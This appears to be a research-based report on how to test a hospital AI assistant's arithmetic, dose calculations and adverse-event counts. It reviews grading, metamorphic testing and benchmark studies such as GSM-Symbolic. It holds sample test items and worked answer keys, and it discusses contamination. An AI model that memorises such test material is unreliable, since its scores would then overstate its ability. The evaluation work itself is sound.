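Templates are enough for testing arithmetic, but real charts contain abbreviations, copied paragraphs, old results and conflicting weights, so they are the best test of whether the assistant can find the right values. They are also expensive to use, because someone qualified has to read each one to establish the answer. Privacy rules limit who may see them, and rare problems may not appear in them at all.

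Synthetic records solve those problems, because the tester decides what happened to the patient before writing the notes. For the adverse-event job, the tester could invent a ward with exactly 40 events and have a second nurse also write up 6 of them, giving 46 descriptions. But invented notes are usually too clean. If a language model writes them, it may describe each fall in the same phrase, or add a fall that the tester never planned, which would make the answer key wrong.

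A compromise is to take de-identified real notes and change a few facts, for instance by converting a weight from kilograms to pounds. The tester then knows the correct answer, and the notes stay as messy as real ones. But each change has to be consistent with the rest of the chart, because a new creatinine value could contradict a doctor's comment that the kidneys are "back to normal". For most hospitals, the sensible mix is thousands of template items for calculation, a few hundred altered or synthetic charts for known hazards, and as many real charts as the experts have time to read.

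### Keeping the test out of training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include public tests and their answers. This is called contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer it has seen but could not work out, so its score will be too high.

The simplest defence against memorised answers is to generate new items shortly before the test, with fresh numbers that make the old answers wrong. Researchers have done this with school mathematics problems. A developer could still train a model on the same templates, which could make the model better at the test's format than at the hospital's real requests.

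A secret test set gives more protection. Nusrat generates the final items from a secret key and has published a digital fingerprint of them, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped the questions. If the items leak, a new key produces a new set. However, each model's provider still receives the questions during testing. A hospital should get the provider to agree not to keep or train on its test questions, and should store the answers on its own computers. It also needs to keep the final items away from the people who write the assistant's instructions, who could unintentionally tune the instructions to the test.

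In July 2026 NIST launched a blind testing programme called AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Organisations can submit unpublished data and a task, developers can submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores (NIST, 2026). This would suit a hospital that has good records but no testing staff. For now the programme is very small. It began with three tests and results from one model, and its first phase will accept very few more. NIST says the first tests involve image analysis for quantum devices, genomics and video, so none is about dosing or counting records. In its *FAQs*, NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

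Keeping a test set secret doesn't fix errors in its answer key, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find. Zhou and colleagues found signs that BIRD's hidden test set may contain the same kinds of errors as its public questions.

### Grading an answer

Grading software has to find the answer in a response before comparing it with the key. If the assistant writes "The clearance is 29.3 mL/min, which is below 30," a grader that takes the last number will read 30 instead of 29.3. Asking for the result in a fixed format avoids most such mistakes, provided the deployed assistant uses that format too. Nusrat traced the failures of three strong models in a pilot and found that four came from faults in the test, three of them in how the grader read answers.

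Units also need a rule. A clearance of 29.3 millilitres per minute is the same as 0.49 millilitres per second, and a grader for general research might accept either. The hospital's grader should reject the answer in millilitres per second, because the hospital requires millilitres per minute and a doctor will compare the number with a dosing chart in that unit.

The hardest choice is the tolerance, meaning how far an answer may be from the key. Take a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.45. Her clearance is

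(140 − 80) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.45) × 0.85 = 29.3 mL/min.

MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance would accept anything from 27.8 to 30.8. If a drug requires a lower dose for values below 30, an answer of 30.5 would pass the test but lead to the wrong dose for her. Rounding her creatinine to 1.4 before calculating produces a similar error, giving 30.4.

| Reported clearance | Possible cause | Within 5% | Correct side of 30 |
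|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Rounding to a whole number | Yes | Yes |
| 27.5 | Small miscalculation | No | Yes |
| 30.5 | Small miscalculation | Yes | No |
| 34.5 | Leaving out the 0.85 | No | No |

The hospital should grade the number and the dose separately. The number could pass if it is within 0.5 of the exact value, which allows for rounding to a whole number. The dose could pass only if it is the one the exact value requires. The requirement also has to state whether to round before or after comparing with the threshold. At a creatinine of 1.42, the clearance of 29.93 rounds to 30, so rounding before the comparison leads to a different dose than rounding after it.

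Nusrat set tolerances by varying the decimal inputs by up to 0.05% and measuring how much the answers changed. Most of the tolerances were 1%. Nusrat then programmed 97 mistakes that a physicist might make and checked which ones the grader would catch. It caught most of the large ones but never caught the omission of either of two small correction factors from a full beam calibration. A hospital can do the same with its own list of mistakes, such as entering a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, using yesterday's creatinine, or leaving out the 0.85 factor for women when estimating creatinine clearance.

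A correct final number can also hide mistakes that cancel out. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a cleaned-up version of MedCalc-Bench and graded the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. An answer counted as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of that drop may reflect a stricter rounding rule, which required an answer with two decimal places to be within 0.005. A language model did the grading, and the researchers compared its grades with human grades on only 46 questions.

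Missing and incomplete answers must also count as wrong, because a doctor waiting for a dose can't use them. In Nusrat's test, Claude Fable 5.1 got 98.5% of its completed calculations right, but only 90.0% of all those it received, mostly because the provider's safety filter blocked some answers and others broke off early.

Finally, the grader needs testing too. Nusrat fed it correct answers, answers just inside and just outside the tolerance, and answers in equivalent and incompatible units. Nusrat also tried answering every question with the same number. This passed at most 8% of items in nearly every category, but 29% in one where the true answers hardly varied, so a model's score of 30% there would show very little about its ability.

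### Testing without an answer key

Even if nobody knows how many adverse events a real year of notes contains, the tester can check whether the assistant's answers are consistent with one another. If the assistant counts 47 events in a set of notes and 45 after the tester shuffles them, at least one count is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It checks relations that must hold between correct answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a broken relation reveals a fault even when the right answer is unknown.

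Several relations apply to the hospital assistant:

- Reordering the notes must not change the total.
- Adding a second copy of a note must not change the number of events.
- The counts for separate wards must add up to the count for the hospital.
- Doubling a patient's creatinine, with everything else the same, must halve the calculated clearance.

Suppose the assistant reports 47 events for the hospital, but 12, 9, 15 and 14 for its four wards, which add up to 50. The errors in those five answers must total at least 3 events. A nurse can use this test to decide which notes to read, though it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

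The tester has to make sure that a relation holds. Ward subtotals add up to the hospital's total for events if each event belongs to exactly one ward. They may not add up for patients, because someone who fell on two wards counts once in the hospital's total and once on each ward. Notes with no ward recorded need a group of their own. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, similarly split records into those that meet a condition, those that don't and those where the answer is unknown. By checking that the parts recombined into the whole, they found 175 bugs in widely used database software, 77 of which produced wrong results.

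Relations between texts are often inexact, unlike most relations between numbers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, mostly checking that small changes to a text left the answer the same. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, but only about 60% of the 937 failures the researchers checked by hand were real. In many of the others, the change had altered the text's meaning.

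Consistency is also much weaker evidence than a correct answer. An assistant that always reported zero events would pass the first three of these tests, and so would one that consistently missed every medication error, so the hospital still needs some notes with a reliable key. However, relations also work on live data. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), an online copy of the 1998 report that introduced the method, recommends it for software already in use. The hospital could shuffle each month's notes and repeat the count.

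## Testing arithmetic

The kidney calculation is the easiest of the assistant's jobs to test, since software can supply the questions and the answers. The hard part is choosing questions that show what kind of mistake the assistant makes. If it gets 98% of a mixed set right, its errors might be random slips, or they might all be subtractions with a negative result. A tester can find out by starting from an easy question and changing one thing at a time.

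### Changing one factor at a time

Each row below pairs an easy item with a harder one that differs in only one way. The last column gives a wrong answer that would suggest a particular mistake.

| Factor | Easy item | Harder item | Telling wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 634 + 256 = 890 | 634 × 256 = 162,304 | 162,204 |
| Number of digits | 41 + 37 = 78 | 41,325,160 + 37,412,618 = 78,737,778 | 450,664,218 |
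| Carries | 634 + 255 = 889 | 634 + 256 = 890 | 880 |
| Decimals | 9.90 − 9.11 = 0.79 | 9.9 − 9.11 = 0.79 | −0.21 |
| Fractions | 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4 | 1/4 + 2/3 = 11/12 | 3/7 |
| Negative numbers | 80 − 35 = 45 | 35 − 80 = −45 | 45 |
| Units | 0.5 mg + 0.25 mg = 0.75 mg | 0.5 mg + 250 micrograms = 0.75 mg | 250.5 mg |
| Percentages | 50 plus 20% is 60 | What number plus 20% is 60? 50 | 48 |
| Powers | 2³ = 8 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | −8 |
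| Logarithms | log₁₀ 100 = 2 | log₁₀ 50 = 1.70 | 3.91 (the natural logarithm) |
| Number format | 1,234 + 500 = 1,734 | 1.234 + 500 = 1.734 (German notation) | 501.234 |
| Chain of steps | Add 3 numbers | Add 30 numbers | A total that leaves one out |

The tester would generate a few hundred versions of each item with different numbers. The Cockcroft–Gault formula rarely involves numbers longer than four digits, so most items should use numbers of about that length. Longer numbers in the remaining items help show where accuracy starts to fall and how close that point is to the hospital's real calculations.

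Testing factors in combination also helps, because they can interact. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, accuracy generally fell as numbers got longer, but among sums of the same length it did not fall steadily as carry chains grew. Most of those results exclude responses cut off by a length limit, so they may overstate the models' accuracy.

Several studies suggest which rows need the most items. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) found that a range of models tended to be less accurate at multiplication and division than at addition and subtraction. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that when the answer was negative, models often gave the right digits but left out the minus sign. On a ward, that mistake would turn a patient's fluid loss of 450 ml into a gain of 450 ml. The researchers could almost always read the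 correct sign from the models' internal activity, even when it was missing from the answer.

Unit conversion errors are a problem even for fairly large models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) planted mistakes in worked solutions and had 13 models continue from them. Wrong calculations cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, but larger models lost much less. Wrong unit conversions still cut the accuracy of mid-sized models by more than 5%. This experiment measures how well a model recovers from a conversion error, and a tester would need separate items to measure how often it makes one.

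### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic*, an addition study from Google, increased one factor, the length of the numbers, far beyond what any hospital would need. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model for only the sum. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. The models date from 2024 or 2025.

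The grading was generous. An answer passed if the correct sum appeared anywhere in it, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as right if either number was the correct sum. Even so, every model that could not run code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Some of this is chance, since with 100 sums at each length and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured score would typically be off by about 3 points. But GPT-5's advantage at lengths divisible by three, which fit its three-digit tokens, was too large to be chance. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated GPT-5's overall accuracy.

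### Misaligned numbers and borderline carries

Most of the errors were misalignment errors or borderline carry errors. A model makes a misalignment error if it shifts one number sideways before adding. For example, it might compute 634 + 255 as 6,340 + 255 and answer 6,595 instead of 889. A model makes a borderline carry error if it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, which gives 899 for the same sum, or if it fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10, which gives 880 instead of 890 for 634 + 256.

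Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about once in 50,000 tries. To identify a borderline carry error, they looked at the first wrong digit and the column to its right. These two kinds of error made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude made mostly carry errors, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, sometimes thousands of digits long.

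The number of places a model shifted a number often matched the number of digits in its tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to read single digits, usually shifted it by one place. However, the single-digit models misaligned numbers more often overall, so splitting every number into single digits would not necessarily solve the problem.

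A carry error is probably more dangerous for the hospital. A doctor may notice that 6,595 is far too large, but 899 looks as reasonable as 889.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for the borderline cases. Since a model writes the leading digit first, it has to estimate each carry in advance. The researchers define a quantity called carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

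Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the tens digit of 634 + 255, Φ is 0.9, so there is no carry. For 634 + 256, Φ is 1.0, so the carry is 1. A small error in the model's internal estimate of Φ can easily produce the wrong carry in either case, but is unlikely to do so when Φ is 0.4.

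In a test of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. A tester can calculate Φ for every digit of every test item and include sums where Φ is close to a whole number.

### When errors are independent

Suppose a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, and one mistake doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n borderline carries is then

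(1 − p)ⁿ.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so about 19% of columns are borderline. A 20-digit sum has about 4 borderline columns and a 100-digit sum about 19. If p, the chance of getting a borderline carry wrong, is 1%, the model will get 96.1% (0.99⁴) of sums with 4 borderline carries right and 82.6% (0.99¹⁹) of sums with 19.

To test this model, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of those carries each AI model got right before its first carry error. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly i successes followed by an error is p(1 − p)ⁱ, where p is the chance of an error at each borderline carry. The results were often close to this formula, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely to make an error at the last borderline carry than it predicts. The comparison also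 left out answers with other kinds of errors, so the formula doesn't account for misalignment.

Long sums may be an efficient way to detect a low error rate, since under the formula each 100-digit sum gives the model about 19 chances to make a carry error. But a hospital can't assume that p is the same for short sums. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model's estimate of the carry gets noisier as the task gets more complex. If so, long sums would make the assistant look worse than it is at adding two weights.

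In random sums, longer numbers also bring more borderline carries, so a test that only increases the length changes both. To separate their effects, the tester can fix the length at 20 digits and compare sums with zero, four and eight borderline carries.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to chains of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability q and never corrects itself, the longest chain it can finish with probability s has ln s ÷ ln q steps. A model therefore has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Real models depart from this formula because their accuracy changes along the chain and they sometimes correct earlier mistakes. The hospital should therefore test long chains directly, for instance by asking for a running fluid balance over 5, 20 and 50 entries and grading every subtotal.

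### Multiplication

Multiplication requires more intermediate results than addition. To multiply 47 by 36, you can work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then add them to get 1,692. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that small models of 2 to 12 layers got fewer than 1% of four-digit multiplications right after standard training. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to store earlier results and retrieve them when writing later digits.

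Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, built a test of 10,000 multiplications and presented each one as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. They measured difficulty by arithmetic load, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. They fitted a curve to estimate the chance of a correct answer at each load. For GPT-5.4 with typed digits, the estimated chance is 99.5% for two three-digit numbers without zeros, 68% for two four-digit numbers and under 1% for two five-digit numbers.

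The form of the question mattered more for some models than for others. The accuracy of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell to half at a load of 70 when the numbers were typed as digits, but at a load of only 51 when they were written as words and shown as pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well with audio as with text. In separate checks, the models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of the errors came from the calculation. The images were clean, though, so a hospital that gives its assistant handwritten charts would have to test those separately.

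Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors at loads up to 100 and began making them only at around 360, in problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. But it took over an hour on each form of the test, while the other models took minutes, and it wrote at least ten times as much text as they did.

Small models are much weaker, and their errors can be hard to spot. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications with factors of up to four digits. The models had to answer directly and got between 25% and 61% right. They did worse on problems with more carries, but their errors did not cluster at borderline carries as they do in addition. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. An error of that size would change the answer to 347 × 256 from 88,832 to, say, 89,832, which is within MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance.

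When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it was off by an even amount 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. The Llama and Gemma models had no such pattern. Because models fail in different ways, the tester should keep the wrong answers as well as the scores.

### Results from newer models

Newer models have improved quickly. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check updated in June 2026, tested models on seven multiplication problems, five times each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 30 right. It did better in Balter and colleagues' test, perhaps because the reasoning settings were different.

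In May 2025, no model had solved the hardest product, but the answer key was wrong at the time because the programming language JavaScript had rounded the expected result. Seven products is also a very small sample, and a model may have memorised the answer to one with such a memorable pattern of digits.

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on 500 arithmetic questions. The model was told to answer immediately and wrote no reasoning first. GPT-5.5 had also scored 100%, so the questions were too easy to show where either model starts to fail. The scores are rounded to whole percentages, so a model with two wrong answers would still score 100%, though its error rate would be four times the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000.

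These results suggest that the addition study is an outdated guide to the best current models. Its methods still apply, and a hospital may use a smaller or older model because it is cheaper or can run on the hospital's own computers.

### What existing number tests miss

Many well-known mathematics tests are no use for finding these weaknesses. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) notes that leading models score above 95% on GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. Newer tests isolate basic skills. Number Cookbook, for example, has 17 tasks, such as comparing, rounding and adding, with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation.

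Ni ran Number Cookbook on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on numbers of ordinary length and on longer ones:

| Model | Ordinary lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

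More reasoning made Gemini much more accurate on long numbers but slightly less accurate on ordinary ones, and used 21 times as many tokens. A higher reasoning setting might therefore cost more without improving accuracy on the hospital's short calculations.

The ranking changed when the numbers appeared inside passages of text. GPT-5.4 had been last on the isolated tasks, but on one set of text passages it came first with 84.8%, ahead of Gemini at about 77% and Claude at 73.2%. A hospital that chose a model by its score on isolated tasks could pick the wrong one for reading patient charts.

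Some of Ni's figures are odd enough to suggest problems with the grading or the answer format. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored ten points higher on word problems with an added clause than on the originals. The survey's list of gaps doesn't depend on those figures. Most of the tests are only in English, and none covers the full range of number formats in real use. A hospital in Germany, where 1.234 means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four, would have to write its own tests.

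### If the model has a calculator

The evidence partly supports the view that a model's unaided arithmetic no longer matters if it can use a calculator. In the addition study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only set-up whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. Its few errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying the result.

Models are not good at judging when they need a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models a calculator for word problems with large numbers and found that some, including GPT-5.5, often failed to use it when it would have helped. Some smaller models used it on almost every question where it made no difference or did harm. All the models got some questions right with the calculator that they had got wrong without it, but a few also got questions wrong that they had got right without it.

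Small changes in the instructions can matter too. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), researchers told models to use a calculator only when working without one risked an error. A Gemma 3 model never used the calculator under those instructions, so the researchers had to write different ones. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) lists other failures, such as a model ignoring a valid result from a tool or rounding it badly.

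A test without tools is therefore still informative if the assistant sometimes calculates without them. Its failure probability is

P(tool not used) × P(wrong when not used) + P(tool used) × P(wrong when used).

Suppose the assistant does 2% of its calculations without the tool and gets 5% of those wrong. These errors alone make up 0.1% of all calculations, which is the hospital's entire limit.

The 5% should come from the calculations where the assistant skipped the calculator tool. If it skips the tool only for easy sums, a general test with the tool removed will overstate the problem. The tester should first run the complete system and record which answers used the tool. Removing the tool is a useful second test because it shows what would happen if the tool failed and the assistant answered anyway. It also helps when someone plans to use the same model without tools.

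Bare arithmetic tests matter least when ordinary software always does the calculation and the model only supplies the inputs. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Goodell and colleagues in which ChatGPT, without tools, gave wrong answers in about a third of trials across 48 clinical calculations. In that study, the model was more accurate when it used purpose-built medical calculators than when it wrote its own code. The 2026 paper tested having models write code after they were given the formula. For a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), writing code worked clearly better than doing the arithmetic itself, but for one with 7 billion the benefit was uncertain.

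The hospital would probably do best with a fixed Cockcroft–Gault calculator that has labelled boxes for age, sex, weight and creatinine. The tester could then focus mainly on whether the assistant enters the right values and copies the result correctly.

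## Testing whether answers survive changes of wording and numbers

An assistant that picks the right values out of a question may pick the wrong ones when a nurse words it differently. Paired testing checks for this by having the tester ask a question, change one thing, ask again and compare the answers. The change is called a perturbation if the tester knows how it affects the correct answer, which may stay the same, change by a known amount or become "cannot be determined".

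### Seven changes to one dosing question

Here is a question for the hospital assistant:

> Mrs Ahmed is an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. Her creatinine this morning was 1.2 mg/dL. Her drug's usual dose is 200 mg. Halve it if creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula is below 40 mL/min. What dose should she get?

Her clearance is 35.4, so the correct dose is 100 mg. The tester might make these changes, one at a time:

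| Change | New version | Effect on the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Mrs Ahmed" becomes "Mrs Novak" | Stays | 100 mg |
| Wording | The last sentence becomes "How much should I give her?" | Stays | 100 mg |
| Number | Creatinine is 1.0 | Clearance rises to 42.5 | 200 mg |
| Order | The dosing rule comes first and her age last | Stays | 100 mg |
| Irrelevant fact | "A year ago her creatinine was 0.9" | Stays | 100 mg |
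| Missing fact | Her weight is gone | Cannot be determined | No dose, weight missing |
| Format | Her details are in a table | Stays | 100 mg |

An assistant that always answered "100 mg" would get five of the seven right, so the tester needs plenty of changes that alter the dose.

The irrelevant fact should be one the assistant could plausibly use by mistake, since a sentence about the weather would rarely cause an error. If the assistant uses last year's creatinine, it will calculate a clearance of 47 and recommend the full dose, so the mistake will show up in the answer.

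Tests that remove a fact need the most care. Deleting the word "woman" is not enough, because "Mrs" and "her" still reveal the patient's sex. With every clue gone, her clearance could be 35.4 or 41.7. The two values call for different doses, so nobody could choose between them. But if her creatinine were 2.0, her clearance would be 21 or 25, and she should get 100 mg either way, so the dose could still be determined without knowing the exact clearance.

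The tester should count pairs where the answer goes from right to wrong after the change separately from pairs where it goes from wrong to right. If 20 pairs in 1,000 go each way, the average score stays the same even though 40 results changed. Some of these would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking a batch of questions twice without changing them shows how often this happens.

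### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions: 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four from OpenAI.

Most of the models did worse on the variants than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied from one set of 100 variants to another, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B.

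The researchers then added irrelevant facts to the questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such facts lowered scores from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for the small model Phi-3-mini.

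Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models of the time could not perform genuine logical reasoning and instead copied reasoning steps from their training data. Their results for questions with new names and numbers only weakly supported this broad claim. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals.

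In 2025, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticized the paper's statistical analysis. In a later version, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results were not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions but rejected those assumptions. They argued that anyone who truly understands a question will also solve it with the names changed, so even small variations count against a model. That standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, although people also make slips. A hospital mainly needs to know how often a model's answers are wrong.

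### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each template. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change, meaning one unlikely to arise by chance. With 20 models, one or so might show such a change by chance alone. After the researchers corrected for this, only the change in Microsoft's phi-2 was still significant. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

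At least one of the largest drops in the original study may have been a mistake. In the 2024 results, Gemma-7b scored 50.0% on the original questions and 25.6% on the variants. A differently trained version of the model was listed with the same 25.6%, which suggests a copying error. In the re-evaluation, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question. A question containing 10 and 1,000 scores 1 + 3 = 4, and making either number ten times larger adds 1. After they adjusted for this score, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant.

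Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers were still small enough for models to handle. When they checked the calculations in one Gemma model's solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Errors add up over a solution, so if a question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. In the re-evaluation, the same model's score fell by 3.4 points in total, so arithmetic errors could explain much of the drop.

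However, number size doesn't fully explain all four of those cases. For the smallest model, gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.42 times the odds on an original. Adjusting for number size raised this ratio only to 0.49, just enough to make the difference statistically non-significant.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that a change had no effect. The re-evaluation used only 100 original questions, so a fall of 7 points could miss significance. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, which suggests that small falls are common among them, though these results aren't independent because all the models answered the same questions.

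Two parts of the 2024 claim still stand. Some models, especially phi-2, did worse when the names and numbers changed, and irrelevant facts caused many errors, though the re-evaluation did not retest irrelevant facts. The evidence doesn't support a general conclusion that language models can't reason. The re-evaluation also doesn't show how today's best models behave, because it left out OpenAI's models and everything released since the original study.

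### Changing only the numbers

Another study, *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026), tried to keep the numbers small. A language model turned each question into a formula and proposed new values. Software checked that the formula gave the original answer, calculated the new answer and edited the question.

For example, in the original problem Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The new version changes the numbers to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

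The researchers started with 1,885 GSM8K questions that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS (120B) had answered correctly. Only 732 of the changed versions passed the researchers' checks. The questions in the other two sets, MAWPS and MultiArith, are shorter and simpler, and about 95% of their changed versions passed.

| Model | All original GSM8K questions | Changed GSM8K | Changed MAWPS | Changed MultiArith |
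|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Barker and colleagues measure each model's fall on the changed questions from 100%, which gives 25.8 points for Gemma4. But only GPT-OSS had answered all the original questions correctly. Gemma4 had scored 81.4% on the full set of 2,000, and probably somewhat more on the questions GPT-OSS got right, so its real fall is smaller than 25.8 points. Even GPT-OSS might not score 100% if asked the original questions again, because some of its correct answers may have been lucky.

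Some of the changed questions may also be faulty. One question gave the number of people per chair twice, so changing it only once would have produced a contradiction. The software checked for such problems, but nobody checked every question by hand. Some long answers may have been marked wrong because they broke off early or the grader couldn't read them.

The near-perfect scores on MultiArith and MAWPS show that new numbers alone don't necessarily cause many errors. GSM8K's longer wording gives both the models and the software that writes the tests more chances to make mistakes.

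### Wording, format and order

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid used a language model to rewrite the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic while keeping their numbers fixed. The model rewrote them in several ways, at up to five levels of severity, and 4,473 tests remained after automatic checks.

The table shows each model's accuracy on the unchanged questions, then a score for each kind of change that gives more weight to heavily altered questions:

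| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Format | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

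Rewording and reformatting barely affected the two strongest models. Typing errors made Phi-4-mini perform much worse, and extra text did the same to GPT-4o mini. Small differences mean little here, because the number of tests varied from one original question to another.

All four models did worse when the question included conflicting instructions, such as one to disregard part of the problem. A patient's notes could contain a similar conflict, such as an old instruction to use last week's weight.

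Older models were more sensitive to layout and order. Golsefid cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format moved accuracy on one task by up to 76 points. In another 2024 study, by Chen and colleagues, reordering the statements of a logic problem cut accuracy by more than 30%. The August study did not test order, so a hospital should test that itself.

### Missing and impossible facts

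*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on eight changed versions of each of 1,319 GSM8K questions. GPT-4 wrote the changed versions, and people had to correct about 19% of them. GPT-4's score fell from 93.3% on the original questions to 85.6% on the changed versions, while people did slightly better on the changed versions.

One of the questions asks how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs. When the researchers removed the number of eggs laid, models should have pointed out that it was missing. Most open models invented an answer instead, and their accuracy on such questions fell almost to zero. Replacing the numbers in a question with others of the same length hardly affected the scores.

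Models now seem to flag missing information more often. In Golsefid's tests, all four models did so 92–95% of the time. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, three of them flagged it only 7–8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model overall, flagged it 47% of the time.

The test may have encouraged this by asking for a final number in a fixed format, which left little room for an objection. GPT-4o mini graded the responses, including its own, and nobody compared its grades with human ones.

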